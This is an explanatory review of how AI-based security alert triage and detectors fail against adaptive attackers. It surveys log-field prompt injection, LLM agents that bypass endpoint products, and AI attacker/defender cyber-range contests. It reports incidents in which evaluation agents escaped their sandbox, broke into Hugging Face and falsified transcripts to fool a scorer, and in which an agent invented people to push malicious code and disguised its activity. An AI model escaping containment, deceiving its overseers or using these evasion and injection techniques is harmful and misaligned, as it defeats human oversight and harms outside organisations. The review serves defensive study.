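The 100% rate may not hold for newer designs. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban point out that recent detectors judge individual programs and files using their meaning and the order of events, so adding frequent, harmless activity helps an attacker less. Few studies have tested this. *MirGuard* (2025) found only a handful that examined this kind of manipulation of provenance graphs, and even fewer that proposed a specific defence.

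### Testing a defence only on old attacks

Goyal and colleagues also tried a general-purpose attack on StreamSpot, the simplest of their five targets. It used reinforcement learning and never succeeded in seven days of running. An attack designed around StreamSpot's weaknesses worked every time, so an evaluator who tried only the general-purpose attack might have wrongly called StreamSpot robust.

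In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in defences for language models. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to produce forbidden content. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose an attack for each defence and adapted it until it worked or they ran out of ideas.

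All the automated attacks repeated a loop of proposing texts, scoring the results, selecting the most promising texts, and updating how they proposed more. One kind used the model's gradients to calculate changes to the text. A second trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, and a third kept the best texts and varied them. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

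In some of the results for prompt injection, the automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
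| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Check text with a separate filter | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Checks text with a separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of older attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. MELON depends partly on a second request that the attacker does not know, much like the random choice that Fogla and colleagues suggested for PAYL. The search still found texts that worked in 76% of cases, even though the attacker did not know the defence existed.

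A defence looks strong against old attacks partly because its designers have seen them, and may have trained the model on them or adjusted its prompt until it blocked them. Real attackers can write new attacks after the defence is in place.

A test on old attacks also measures how many of them fail, but an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a defence stops 99% of attempts. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 attempts, it is about 95%. An adaptive attacker should do better, because each attempt can build on the last.

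The filters also failed because many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business messages and did not obviously try to override the user's instructions. A filter strict enough to catch them would flag many harmless texts too, which SOC analysts would have to examine.

These rates do not predict how often an intruder would fool a triage model, because none of the tests involved security alerts. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attacks a large computing budget, and the automated attack on the filters could see each filter's confidence score. But the human competitors had only limited feedback, and on a selected set of cases they collectively broke every defence, while the automated search broke 69%. It would therefore be unwise to rely on a defence just because its verdicts are hard to observe.

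One response is to train a detector on new attacks as an adaptive attacker produces them. After McFadden and colleagues did this for Android malware, two attacks with full access to the detector each succeeded less than 17% of the time. The benefit shrank when the attacker could make kinds of changes that the training had not covered. Because software changes over time, the detector also needs updating on newer apps, and this weakened its resistance until the researchers adapted the updating method. Intrusion detection has the further difficulty, described in *MirGuard*, that there are few malicious examples to train on.

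### AI systems that search for evasions

Building an adaptive attack used to take an expert days or weeks for each target. In 2026, three studies automated much of this work.

| System | Targets | What the attacker sees | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 7 Android malware detectors | Only "benign" or "malicious" | The detector accepts malware | 78.8% on average |
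| AutoBypass | 7 commercial endpoint products | Alerts, blocked programs and system activity | The program runs without being blocked or causing a high-confidence alert | All 7 bypassed, with a peak rate of 90% |
| BypassGym | 6 endpoint products | Which checks failed | The program runs and stays in control, whatever alerts it causes | 71 of 90 runs |

McFadden and colleagues' REPLICANT is a reinforcement-learning program, not a language model. It trains on a substitute detector and learns a general method for deciding what to change in a piece of malware and when to try the result on the real target. When transferred to the target, this method had a success rate 82% higher, in relative terms, than individual pieces of malware that had evaded the substitute. An attacker may therefore learn a lot about a detector without sending it anything.

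*Mutate to Bypass* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2026) describes AutoBypass, a team of language-model agents that writes a program, tests it against a security product and revises it. The agents use a library of published security knowledge, which raised the success rates of small models that can run on modest hardware from 27–53% to 43–83%. The attacker already has an ordinary user's access to the machine, so the results do not cover how an intruder gets in.

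*BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from some of the same researchers, is the most useful of the three for comparing products and models. It asked five inexpensive models to run a supplied remote-control program on a Windows machine protected by a security product. Each model tried three such programs against each of six products, for a total of 90 runs. Each run allowed up to ten rounds of revision. To pass, the program had to keep running, carry out a command and transfer files in both directions.

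Without help from an agent, the supplied programs passed in 3 of 18 combinations. The agents passed in 71 of 90 runs. Windows Defender stopped none of its 15 runs, while Bitdefender stopped 10. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash passed 17 of its 18 runs and Qwen3.7 Plus passed 10. All the models were cheap, so stronger ones might do better.

In 58 of the 71 successful runs, the agent needed only one test against the product. When the researchers repeated the tests one to four weeks later, after giving the products a day to update, 62 of the 71 programs still worked. Kaspersky improved most, stopping 5 of the 13 programs that had got past it. The models' refusals gave little protection. One agent declined 35 times in a single run and then completed the task.

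The researchers also varied the feedback for two of the models. With only one test against the product, the two models together passed 28 of 36 runs. The total was the same when they were told only whether each attempt had passed or failed, and rose to 32 when they were told which checks had failed. This suggests that defenders should be careful about revealing why they blocked something, although a difference of four runs could easily be chance. REPLICANT also shows that a verdict alone can be enough for an attacker who has practised elsewhere.

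BypassGym ignores alerts, so a product that recorded the program, recognised it as malicious and warned the SOC would still count as bypassed if it did not stop the program. The results therefore do not measure evasion of alert triage. Yuan and colleagues ignored alerts because the products do not report them consistently, and because an attacker may not care about an alert if the commands still run. The number of successful programs that raised no alert could be anything from 0 to 71.

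The endpoint checks also lasted less than two minutes, so an analyst who took 9 to 18 minutes per alert, as in the university SOC, would not have finished reading one before the check ended. In a real intrusion, that analyst might still stop the attack before it did much damage. AutoBypass comes closer to measuring silent evasion because it excludes high-confidence alerts, but a SOC's triage model may also receive lower-confidence ones. The two studies show that automatic blocking is unreliable against these agents, which makes decisions on the remaining alerts more important.

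### What changes when the detector reads language

The same kind of search works against a triage model. The attacker looks for a version of the record that the model will close while the attack still succeeds. AIDA's miss rate of 3.1% comes from recorded attacks, so, like the near-zero rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned, it does not measure how often the model would miss attacks adapted through such a search.

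The particular tricks transfer less well to a language model, which does not judge a program by its byte frequencies and can read the file names that StreamSpot discards. It may also recognise one harmful command among many ordinary ones. An attacker might still hide that command by generating more events than the model receives, since Canale's set-up passes on at most 25 per alert.

A model that judges meaning can also misjudge it. To evade pH or PAYL, an attacker had to change the attack or surround it with other activity. If a triage model reads the intruder's typed reason for needing emergency access, the intruder can change only that cover story and leave the login, the program and the transfer unchanged. The attacker then has no difficulty keeping the attack functional, which is the hardest constraint to satisfy when altering malware.

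The intruder can also change the words of the typed reason almost as freely as Pierazzi and colleagues describe for images, because changing them doesn't affect the rest of the attack. A command line gives less freedom because the computer still has to run it. In the older research, a human inspector usually judged plausibility as a separate test. A triage model's score depends partly on plausibility, so an intruder who searches for a lower score is also searching for a more convincing explanation.

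## AI attackers in defended networks

Nobody acted on the alerts in the endpoint tests, but a defender in a real network can change passwords, block addresses and disconnect machines during an attack. Researchers have now run AI attackers against such defenders, and in July 2026 AI agents attacked real organisations without being instructed to. AI attackers can clearly succeed in a watched network, but there is much less evidence that they change their behaviour to fool whoever is watching.

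### Results with and without an AI defender

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attack and defence. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran attacking agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on several ranges, first with no defender and then against a language-model defender. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that an organisation can run on its own hardware. It knew the network's layout, held administrator passwords and could read the SIEM. On the two most realistic ranges, it also had 30 minutes to prepare. The attacker took over the following numbers of machines on those two ranges.

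| Range | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | Alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 11 in 4.2 hours | 6 in 12.2 hours | 11 in 4.8 hours |
| Military | 16 in about 48 hours | None in 6.9 hours | None in 4.7 hours |

According to the paper, defenders reduced the attacker's success *to* between 0% and 55%. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from much the same team, gives this as a reduction *by* 0% to 55%. The earlier wording fits the data, since six machines are 55% of 11, and going from 16 machines to none is a fall of 100%. But the 0% to 55% figures exclude the weaker defences, such as alias2-mini on the enterprise range, which saved no machines. They also count only machines, and with Opus 4.6 defending the enterprise range, the attacker still copied the password data for every account in the domain about 4.5 hours into the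 contest.

The military comparison is uneven, which weakens the defenders' apparent complete success. The undefended attacker needed five sessions to take 16 machines and took only 3 in its first, which lasted 4.2 hours, about as long as the defended sessions. Alias2-mini also contributed little, since it put its firewall rules on its own machine, monitored the wrong part of the network and never detected the attacker. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts, which were there from the start, provided most of the protection.

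On two simpler ranges, with 6 and 30 machines, the attacker had an hour to capture planted files. Guarding a single machine in the larger network made almost no difference. Defenders that covered every machine reduced captures to zero, but in the larger network they did this by making every server unreachable. The score counted only captured files, so it did not penalise defenders for also locking out the organisation's staff.

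The researchers ran each defended combination only once, so the percentages deserve little weight. In another undefended session on the enterprise range, some workstations crashed, so the attacker took only 6 machines, the same number it took against Opus 4.6.

### What the attacker learned from the defender's records

The Opus 4.6 defender on the enterprise range changed all the domain's passwords but left the default passwords on the SIEM and on Velociraptor, a platform that collects evidence from an organisation's machines and can run commands on them. The SIEM had logged the commands that set the new passwords. The attacker logged in to the SIEM, found an administrator's new password in those logs and used it to take over the domain.

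In another run, the two agents shared a computer, and the attacker found the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. A defending agent's prompt and logs may be as valuable to an intruder as the systems it protects.

Access to the SIEM would also help an intruder evade alert triage. The intruder could see which actions had raised alerts and, if the SOC stored the triage model's verdicts there, which explanations the model had accepted. It could use this feedback when retrying, instead of having to guess the outcome from locked accounts. In the experiments, however, the attackers seem to have sought SIEM access mainly for other purposes. One attacker in the later paper searched more than 48,000 alerts for usernames.

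### Twenty contests and the takeover of Velociraptor

Balassone and colleagues reused the enterprise and military ranges for 20 contests. The attacker was always Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five well-known state-linked hacking groups. Each imitation faced both defending models on both ranges, for about five and a half hours.

The defenders lost all 10 contests on the enterprise range, where attackers took between 2 and 12 machines. On the military range, all 10 contests ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. In one of these, the attacker took two machines, but only after the defender's session had ended.

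In 8 of the 10 enterprise losses, the attackers took over Velociraptor using unchanged default passwords. They could then run commands with full privileges on the machines it managed. None of the five group profiles described this method, so the attackers apparently found it independently each time.

Balassone and colleagues attribute the results to network layout, because the military range separates its segments more strictly. This is plausible, but the ranges also differed in password strength, and five and a half hours was short for the military range even without a defender. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which builds such agents commercially and developed alias2-mini. The company therefore benefits if AI attackers look dangerous and its own defender looks competent.

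The researchers also measured stealth by the time from the attacker's first action to the defender's first alert or response. Defenders noticed the attacker in 13 contests, taking between 8 minutes and about 2 hours. The individual results show another four contests in which the defender never noticed the attacker, although the paper's text gives the number as three. The remaining three contests gave no usable measurement.

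Early detection did not guarantee a good result. In the contest with the fastest detection, at 8 minutes, the attacker went on to take 12 machines, including the defender's own. In another, the defender never noticed the attacker, which took the whole domain in 84 minutes. Changing the passwords on the security tools before the attack helped more than noticing the attack quickly.

### Were the attackers trying to hide?

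Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker to work slowly, blend in with normal traffic and remove its traces. It still scanned the network and guessed passwords thousands of times, which made it easy to detect. They acknowledge that this probably made the defenders look better than they would against a quieter attacker.

The attackers in the 20 contests were similar. They did not disguise their traffic or encrypt their control channels, and defenders detected them mainly by their scanning and password guessing. When a defender blocked them, they looked for another route. In the earlier study, the attacker on the military range spent about six hours trying to get around a block on its address. An attacker would try to get around a block to continue its attack, whether or not it cared about being detected.

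Taking over Velociraptor hid the attackers' commands, which looked like ordinary administration. But it also gave the attackers control of many machines at once, which was reason enough to do it even without the concealment. The two contests in which attackers sabotaged the monitoring tools are better evidence of deliberate evasion. The range experiments show that AI attackers can disable or misuse a monitor, but they are only weak evidence that attackers plan their attacks to evade one.

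### Why a triage model cannot repair a captured sensor

An attacker who runs a command through the management platform Velociraptor may leave an accurate record that the platform started a program with full privileges. This also happens during routine maintenance, so a triage model has to determine whether someone other than the security team sent the command. It may be able to do this if it can check a separate list of planned work.

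An attacker who controls the recording itself creates a harder problem. Let *I* stand for an intrusion and *R* for the record that reaches the model. Bayes' rule can be written as odds:

P(I|R) / P(not I|R) = [P(I) / P(not I)] × [P(R|I) / P(R|not I)]

The last ratio measures how much the record should change the model's estimate of whether an attack is under way. If the attacker can make the sensor produce exactly what it would produce on an ordinary day, the ratio is 1 and the record contains no information about the attack. A better model would reach the same answer, and more searches would not help if they all returned records from the same sensor. They might even make a model like AIDA's Judge, which can close an alert after a sufficiently complete search, more confident that nothing was wrong.

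When an attacker compromises a monitoring tool, the only remedy is evidence from other systems, which need separate passwords and administrators. On the enterprise range, the SIEM and Velociraptor both had default passwords, so the attacker could get into both. A sensor that suddenly stops reporting can also be a useful warning.

### An attacker that learns how the defender caught it

*ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tests adaptation more directly. The attacker already has access to a Windows server and must complete one of five tasks, such as stealing passwords or copying data out. In each round, the attacker acts, and the defender, a language model, reads the server's activity log. A third model then judges the defender's evidence. If the evidence is good enough, the attacker loses that round's gains and is told how the defender caught it.

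The defender had weak, medium and strong versions. The weak defender had no detection rules and read logs full of ordinary activity. The medium defender had four detection rules and logs without that ordinary activity. The strong defender also had its own earlier detections and information about the attacker's usual techniques. The researchers ran ZERO-APT and three other attack systems 100 times against each version. The table gives the success rates of ZERO-APT and two of the others.

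| Defender | Aurora: script written in advance | Claude Code: told only whether it succeeded | ZERO-APT: told how it was caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 84% | 94% | 94% |
| Medium | 20% | 63% | 77% |
| Strong | 0% | 37% | 52% |

A security operations center (SOC) that tested the strong defender only against Aurora would have recorded no successes in 100 attacks, but the same defender failed in about half of its contests against ZERO-APT. The three systems differ in more than their feedback, so the table does not show how much an explanation alone helps. But Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, did fairly well with only a success or failure message.

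Against ZERO-APT, the defender's true-positive rate rose with its grade, from 3.3% to 31.4% to 49.1%. Zheng and Zhu leave out rounds in which the defender raised no alarm, so this rate is not recall. The medium defender is supposed to represent a typical security operations center (SOC), but most SOC logs include ordinary activity, and the researchers did not test rules on such noisy logs. On the other hand, a real defender might disconnect the server after catching the attacker, which this one could not do.

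In one run, after the defender caught one method of gaining higher privileges, the attacker estimated that similar methods would probably also be detected. It switched to a method that its library of techniques listed as producing the fewest log events, and succeeded. The system's designers had supplied both the explanation and the library, so the run shows that a model can adapt to a monitor when people build it to do so, but not how often a model would do so unprompted.

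### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. Agents in these tests escaped their isolated environment through a server that supplied software packages. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

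OpenAI had earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep (a search for reachable services) on June 27. Responders traced it to the evaluation and advised that the run could continue. After the package server failed on July 5, another alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline and blocked the routes the agents had used, but resumed the tests on July 7. The next day, agents began using a different flaw to reach the internet.

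The June 27 alert looked benign. The sweep came from an authorised test, but the agents were already taking unauthorised actions. A triage model with the same context might well have closed the alert, because a true explanation for part of the activity can mislead as effectively as a cover story.

OpenAI next detected suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the break-in. It connected the activity to the break-in on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the intrusion (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

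A language model helped detect the AI attackers at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language-model triage on security telemetry, in which a correlation between several signals exposed the intruders. But Hugging Face does not say how many of the attack's alerts the model closed, so the case gives no wrongful closure rate. It also does not report any attempt to influence the model, although the intruders' activity included decoys.

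The intruders moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that it had taken too long to get a person's attention.

Language models also sped up the investigation, analysing more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally have taken people days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own hardware instead. ESET suspected that UAC-0099 was trying to provoke this kind of refusal with its script, but at Hugging Face ordinary evidence of an attack was enough to trigger it.

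### Agents that falsified their own records

METR found clearer evidence of deliberate adaptation to a monitor than any of the range experiments did. Many of the OpenAI agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to alter or delete those transcripts. They succeeded in making a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained such falsifications, all small.

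The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not a SOC, and as METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented the check they expected. They still worked out what an unseen monitor might look for and changed the evidence to suit it, which makes them informed attackers. A transcript is a kind of telemetry about an agent, so an investigator who relied on it alone would have the same problem as a triage model that relies on a sensor the attacker controls.

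### The AI Security Institute incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a separate incident on July 28, 2026, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. AISI's *Incident Report* credits the detection to general security monitoring and does not mention a language model playing a part in it. Staff looked at the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. They then searched the transcripts for other cases, using automated scanning and expert review.

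AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models and deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused.

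The agent set off AISI's alarm by using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the project. The unauthorised activity had started on July 25 and continued for up to three days before anyone at AISI noticed. AISI says that monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran could have caught it sooner.

When someone publicly challenged its code, this agent adapted by editing its earlier activity to look harmless, and it considered continuing under a new identity. No one had told it to deceive anyone. AISI cautions that it cannot yet tell to what extent the agent believed it was acting in a fictional test.

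### Attacks by people using AI

People also use AI in real attacks. Balassone and colleagues cite a report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which identified at least five malware families that use language models to write and disguise code during an attack. Google's team linked the malware to several groups, including APT28, a Russian military intelligence unit that was one of the five groups imitated in the range contests. The team also documented the first known case of an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw.

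AISI still considers standard security practice the most effective response. The enterprise range supports this, because the attacker in the undefended network used only default or reused passwords and legitimate administrative tools, and exploited no software flaws. But good practice might not have stopped the OpenAI agents, which found and used previously unknown flaws in the package server.

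## Instructions placed in log fields

To plant instructions for a model that reads web pages or documents, an attacker must first get the text into something the model will open. Logs remove that step because the server records every request to a public website, including the parts the visitor wrote. When someone probes the site for weaknesses, the SIEM may raise an alert that sends the record to a triage model. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a single request can therefore deliver both an attack and an instruction to ignore it.

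The defender can't discard instructions placed in log fields, because they are part of the evidence, and the model receives them in the same stream as its own instructions. Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers largely fixed by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no such separation. Training makes them more likely to follow some text than other text, but well-chosen text can overcome this tendency.

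### From the log to the model

A SIEM may shorten, re-encode or drop a field before the injected text reaches an agent. Seymour therefore catalogued which attacker-written fields pass through a production SIEM, and tested whether text in each one reaches and influences the agents behind the SIEM.

Log fields may hold more text than defenders expect. LevelBlue, a security company, read that Windows usernames were limited to 20 characters. It then attempted a login with a 120-character username and a 120-character domain name, and Windows logged both in full when the login failed.

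LevelBlue next put instructions in those two fields and asked a model to summarise the event. The summary gave a false computer name and source address, although the record contained the true ones. Windows records the source address itself, so an attacker normally can't falsify it in the log. But an analyst who read only the summary would have investigated the wrong machine. This was a single demonstration with a very short system prompt. Microsoft decided the issue did not need immediate fixing.

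In a talk at Black Hat Asia, Nakajima (2026) noted that injections aimed at AI-based security analysis had already appeared in practice, but asked whether they were a realistic threat to SOCs. That depends on how often they work, and published success rates range from zero to 96%.

### Which texts worked

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2024. For each condition they generated 200 logs, 120 of them from attacks such as password guessing and attempts to smuggle commands into a database. They added one of four kinds of text to a field of each attack log:

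- a direct order to disregard earlier instructions and call the event benign
- a false claim of authority, written as if it came from the SOC's own staff
- forged structure, which imitates the end of the log followed by a finished verdict
- a disguised order, made to look like encoded data

The model had to give a verdict, write a summary or recommend a response. The researchers ran each combination with no defence and with three defences. The first marked every field as untrusted data, the second added a filter that deleted suspicious phrases, and the third marked the fields and restricted the model's output to a few fixed answers.

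Direct orders never changed a verdict, and disguised orders failed at all three jobs. The other two kinds of text succeeded at the following rates.

| Text and job | No defence | Fields marked | Marked and filtered | Marked, output restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority, verdict | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority, summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority, recommendation | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
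| Forged structure, verdict | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Forged structure, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Forged structure, recommendation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Each rate has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be chance.

The disguised orders serve as a rough control because they had no effect on the model. It never labelled those attacks benign, so it could evidently recognise them. The false claim of authority made it call 68% of them benign. Such claims can take the form of forged approvals from managers, urgent requests from vendors or false security exceptions, all of which appear in *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that manage networks.

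Summarising was the task most vulnerable to injection, probably because a summary lets the model choose what to omit. Pandey and Bhujang counted an injection as successful if the summary left out the attack, played it down or declared it harmless. With forged structure and no defence, 96% of summaries failed in one of these ways, but almost none explicitly labelled the log benign. Software that checked summaries for a benign label would therefore have missed nearly all of the failures. In one example, the model described an obvious attack on a database as "routine application traffic".

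This weakness matters because summarising alerts looks like the safest way to use a language model, with the decision left to the analyst.

### Larger tests with higher success rates

Karanjai and colleagues built LogInject, a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial, and presented it at USENIX Security in 2026. They tested three production models against attacks with four goals: hiding activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking over the model's output. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% on the most vulnerable model.

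They also split an injection across several log entries. Each fragment is harmless by itself, so a filter that checks entries separately finds nothing wrong, but the model reads the entries together and can combine them. Split injections worked 76.4% of the time.

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026), presented at the same conference, reported attacks on agents that diagnose faults in computer systems and propose or carry out repairs. The attacker was an outsider who knew nothing about the agent. A program explored the public parts of an application and sent faulty requests to make the application log errors containing the attacker's text. On one test application, 120 requests produced 29 such log entries. The large number of errors also triggered the alert that started the agent.

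The text contained a false explanation for the errors and a matching repair that would weaken the system, such as going back to a software version with a known flaw. It did not order the agent to do anything unrelated to its job. The researchers tested this on three applications with two agent designs, two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs, running each combination five times. The agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials.

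The agents often added correct details that were not in the attacker's text, such as the exact version of the web server. These details made the false diagnosis more convincing to anyone who had to approve the repair.

None of the standard injection phrases worked. The researchers combined ten well-known phrases with one of the same harmful repairs and tried each three times on the set-up that had been easiest to attack. The agent recognised the text as malicious in more than half of the runs and ignored it in most of the others. A false diagnosis succeeded by misleading the agent rather than commanding it, since it looked like the answer the agent was searching for.

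Pasquini and colleagues expect their attacks to transfer to AI-run security operations centers, which read similar records with similar tools, but they did not test any. Their expectation is reasonable, because a triage agent looks for an explanation of an alert much as a repair agent looks for the cause of a fault.

### A paired test with almost no effect

Canale obtained a very different result with two Google models, flash-lite and Gemini 4. He added fixed, instruction-like strings to fields that an attacker could write, such as command lines and typed justifications, and compared each case with an otherwise identical one without the strings. He needed the comparison because a triage model closes some attack alerts even without injected strings, and those closures would otherwise be counted as effects of the injection.

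When he put the strings in half of all writable fields, they appeared in 13 of the attack cases given to flash-lite and 7 of those given to Gemini 4. Neither model closed a case because of them. In a second version, he put the strings in every field of the attack's events that the attacker could write. They led flash-lite to close one case, but it also kept open three that it had closed without them. Gemini 4 closed none and rated injected cases as malicious.

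About 10% of verdicts changed between paired runs for other reasons, so flash-lite's single closure could easily be noise. The test also had only 13 cases, so strings that worked 20% of the time would still fail in all of them about one time in 18.

The strings also had little effect on the small Qwen model that Canale trained for triage. After supervised training, it closed 28% of the attack prompts with or without them. After reinforcement learning, it closed 15% without them and 9% with them. An obvious instruction in a log can itself be a warning sign, so an attacker who includes one may make detection more likely.

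### Why the results differ

Two other tests help explain the spread. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) asked eight models to investigate faults from cloud logs and gave them tools to run commands. It placed harmful commands in 32 log records and tested each record five times per model. *The blind sentinel*, from the Emerging Evaluations Project, had five open models summarise network security logs under nine conditions, and 362 of 2,250 runs counted as breaches.

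| Study | Model's job | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | Judge one log | Attack labelled benign | 0% to 68% |
| Pandey and Bhujang | Summarise one log | Attack omitted, played down or declared harmless | 0% to 96% |
| Karanjai and colleagues | Analyse logs | Any of four attacker goals | 83.4% on average |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Diagnose and repair a fault | Agent proposes the attacker's repair | 90% |
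| Shah | Investigate and repair a fault | Agent issues the attacker's exact command | 0% to 86.2% |
| Emerging Evaluations Project | Summarise logs | Confirmed breach | 16.1% |
| Canale | Triage an alert | Alert closed only because of the text | 1 case for flash-lite, none for Gemini 4 |

Differences in the injected text explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Canale's strings were mostly direct orders, which also failed in Pandey and Bhujang's verdict test and in Pasquini and colleagues' comparison. The high attack success rates in those two studies came from false authority, forged structure and false diagnoses. Canale's paired test therefore gives little reason to think that Gemini 4 would resist a false claim of authority.

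The success of these attacks also depends on the model's generation. Pandey and Bhujang wrote a simple simulator that imitated a model's behaviour as described in earlier research. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended model, but the real rate was 0%, presumably because developers had trained newer models to resist the best-known attacks. Newer models from the same company can still differ. In Shah's test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the attacker's exact command, while the larger Opus 4.6 did so in 8.8% of trials. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, had the highest rate, at 86.2%.

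A model's low attack success rate in one test may not carry over to another product that uses the model. SC Media reported in August 2026 that attacks using poisoned error logs succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code running on Sonnet 4.6, which had a 0% rate in Shah's test. In one version of the attack, an attacker could plant the record just by triggering an access error. The researchers behind the attack found at least 48 organisations with set-ups that might be vulnerable.

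Instructions from the operator can also change the result greatly. Shah's main prompt said that the model could investigate and fix problems. When he added a sentence forbidding it to carry out fixes, GPT-4o's rate fell from 52.5% to 0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 53.8% to 1.9%, though Llama's fell only to 30%. This approach would be less useful for alert triage, because the equivalent instruction would be never to close an alert, and a model that followed it would save analysts very little work.

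The attack success rate can depend on how success is defined, even within one set of trials. Sonnet 4.6 recognised the injection in 72% of Shah's trials and never issued the attacker's exact command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19%. It issued no dangerous commands in 50 trials with harmless logs, so the injected records probably influenced it. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so counting every dangerous command as a success would overstate the attack's effect on Llama.

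The amount of other evidence probably matters too, although none of these studies isolates its effect. Pandey and Bhujang's model evaluated each log alone. Canale's models received up to 25 events, along with facts about staff and devices that the attacker could not write and that might contradict the injected text.

### Marking fields as untrusted

The simplest defence is to put each field between markers and tell the model to treat the contents as data. This adds almost no overhead, and in Pandey and Bhujang's test it reduced the success rate of false-authority attacks on verdicts from 68% to 15%. It helped much less with summaries, where forged-structure attacks still succeeded 75% of the time.

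The markers around a log field are text, so an attacker can imitate them. Software can prevent this by escaping marker-like characters before the model reads the field, but escaping doesn't stop false claims of authority, which don't depend on markers. The model has to read the field to judge the event, and a false claim can affect that judgment even when the model treats it as data.

Canale's triage prompt also told the models to treat every field as untrusted. He did not run the paired test without that sentence, so it is unclear how much the sentence contributed to the low success rate. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on Spotlighting, a more elaborate form of marking, succeeded more than 95% of the time.

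### Filtering suspicious text

A filter looks for injected instructions and removes them or blocks the record. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, adding a phrase filter to the markers reduced the success rate of forged structure from 75% to 27% in summaries and from 37% to 8% in recommendations. It did not help with verdicts, and the success rate of direct orders in summaries rose from 5% to 15%. The filter may have deleted words that would have helped the model detect the attack.

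Commercial filters missed nearly all of Shah's 32 harmful log records. Microsoft's Prompt Shield flagged one and Google's Model Armor flagged none. An open-source filter from Protect AI flagged one harmful record and one harmless one. The filters caught the same injected texts when he removed the surrounding log format. He concludes that timestamps, service names and other log formatting make the injected text look like normal operational content. Most of the text was also written to resemble such content.

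Pasquini and colleagues' false diagnoses also got past three detectors, including Prompt Shield. A stricter filter could block legitimate error messages and maintenance notes, which often contain recommendations and commands too. To avoid this, the filter would have to judge whether a recommendation was genuine, which is close to the problem the triage model was supposed to solve.

### Restricting the output

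A SOC can restrict the model to fixed answers such as benign, suspicious and malicious. This completely prevents some attacks, such as those that make the model leak a password or give an analyst a false address in a summary.

Restricting the model to a fixed list of answers doesn't prevent an attacker from distorting its judgement, because the model reads the injected text before it answers and the answer the attacker wants is on the list. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, false claims of authority succeeded in 33% of verdicts with restricted output, compared with 15% when the fields were only marked. They suggest that having fewer options pushed more of the model's doubtful decisions towards benign. Another possibility is that some free-form answers contained useful doubts that were lost when software reduced each answer to a label.

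Restricted output reduced the overall average success rate the most, from 26.6% to 11.8%, but half of the texts in that average rarely or never worked. For false authority and forged structure alone, the filter and restricted output performed about equally well. Each reduced the average from 51% to about 23%, compared with 33% for markers. The researchers did not test the two together.

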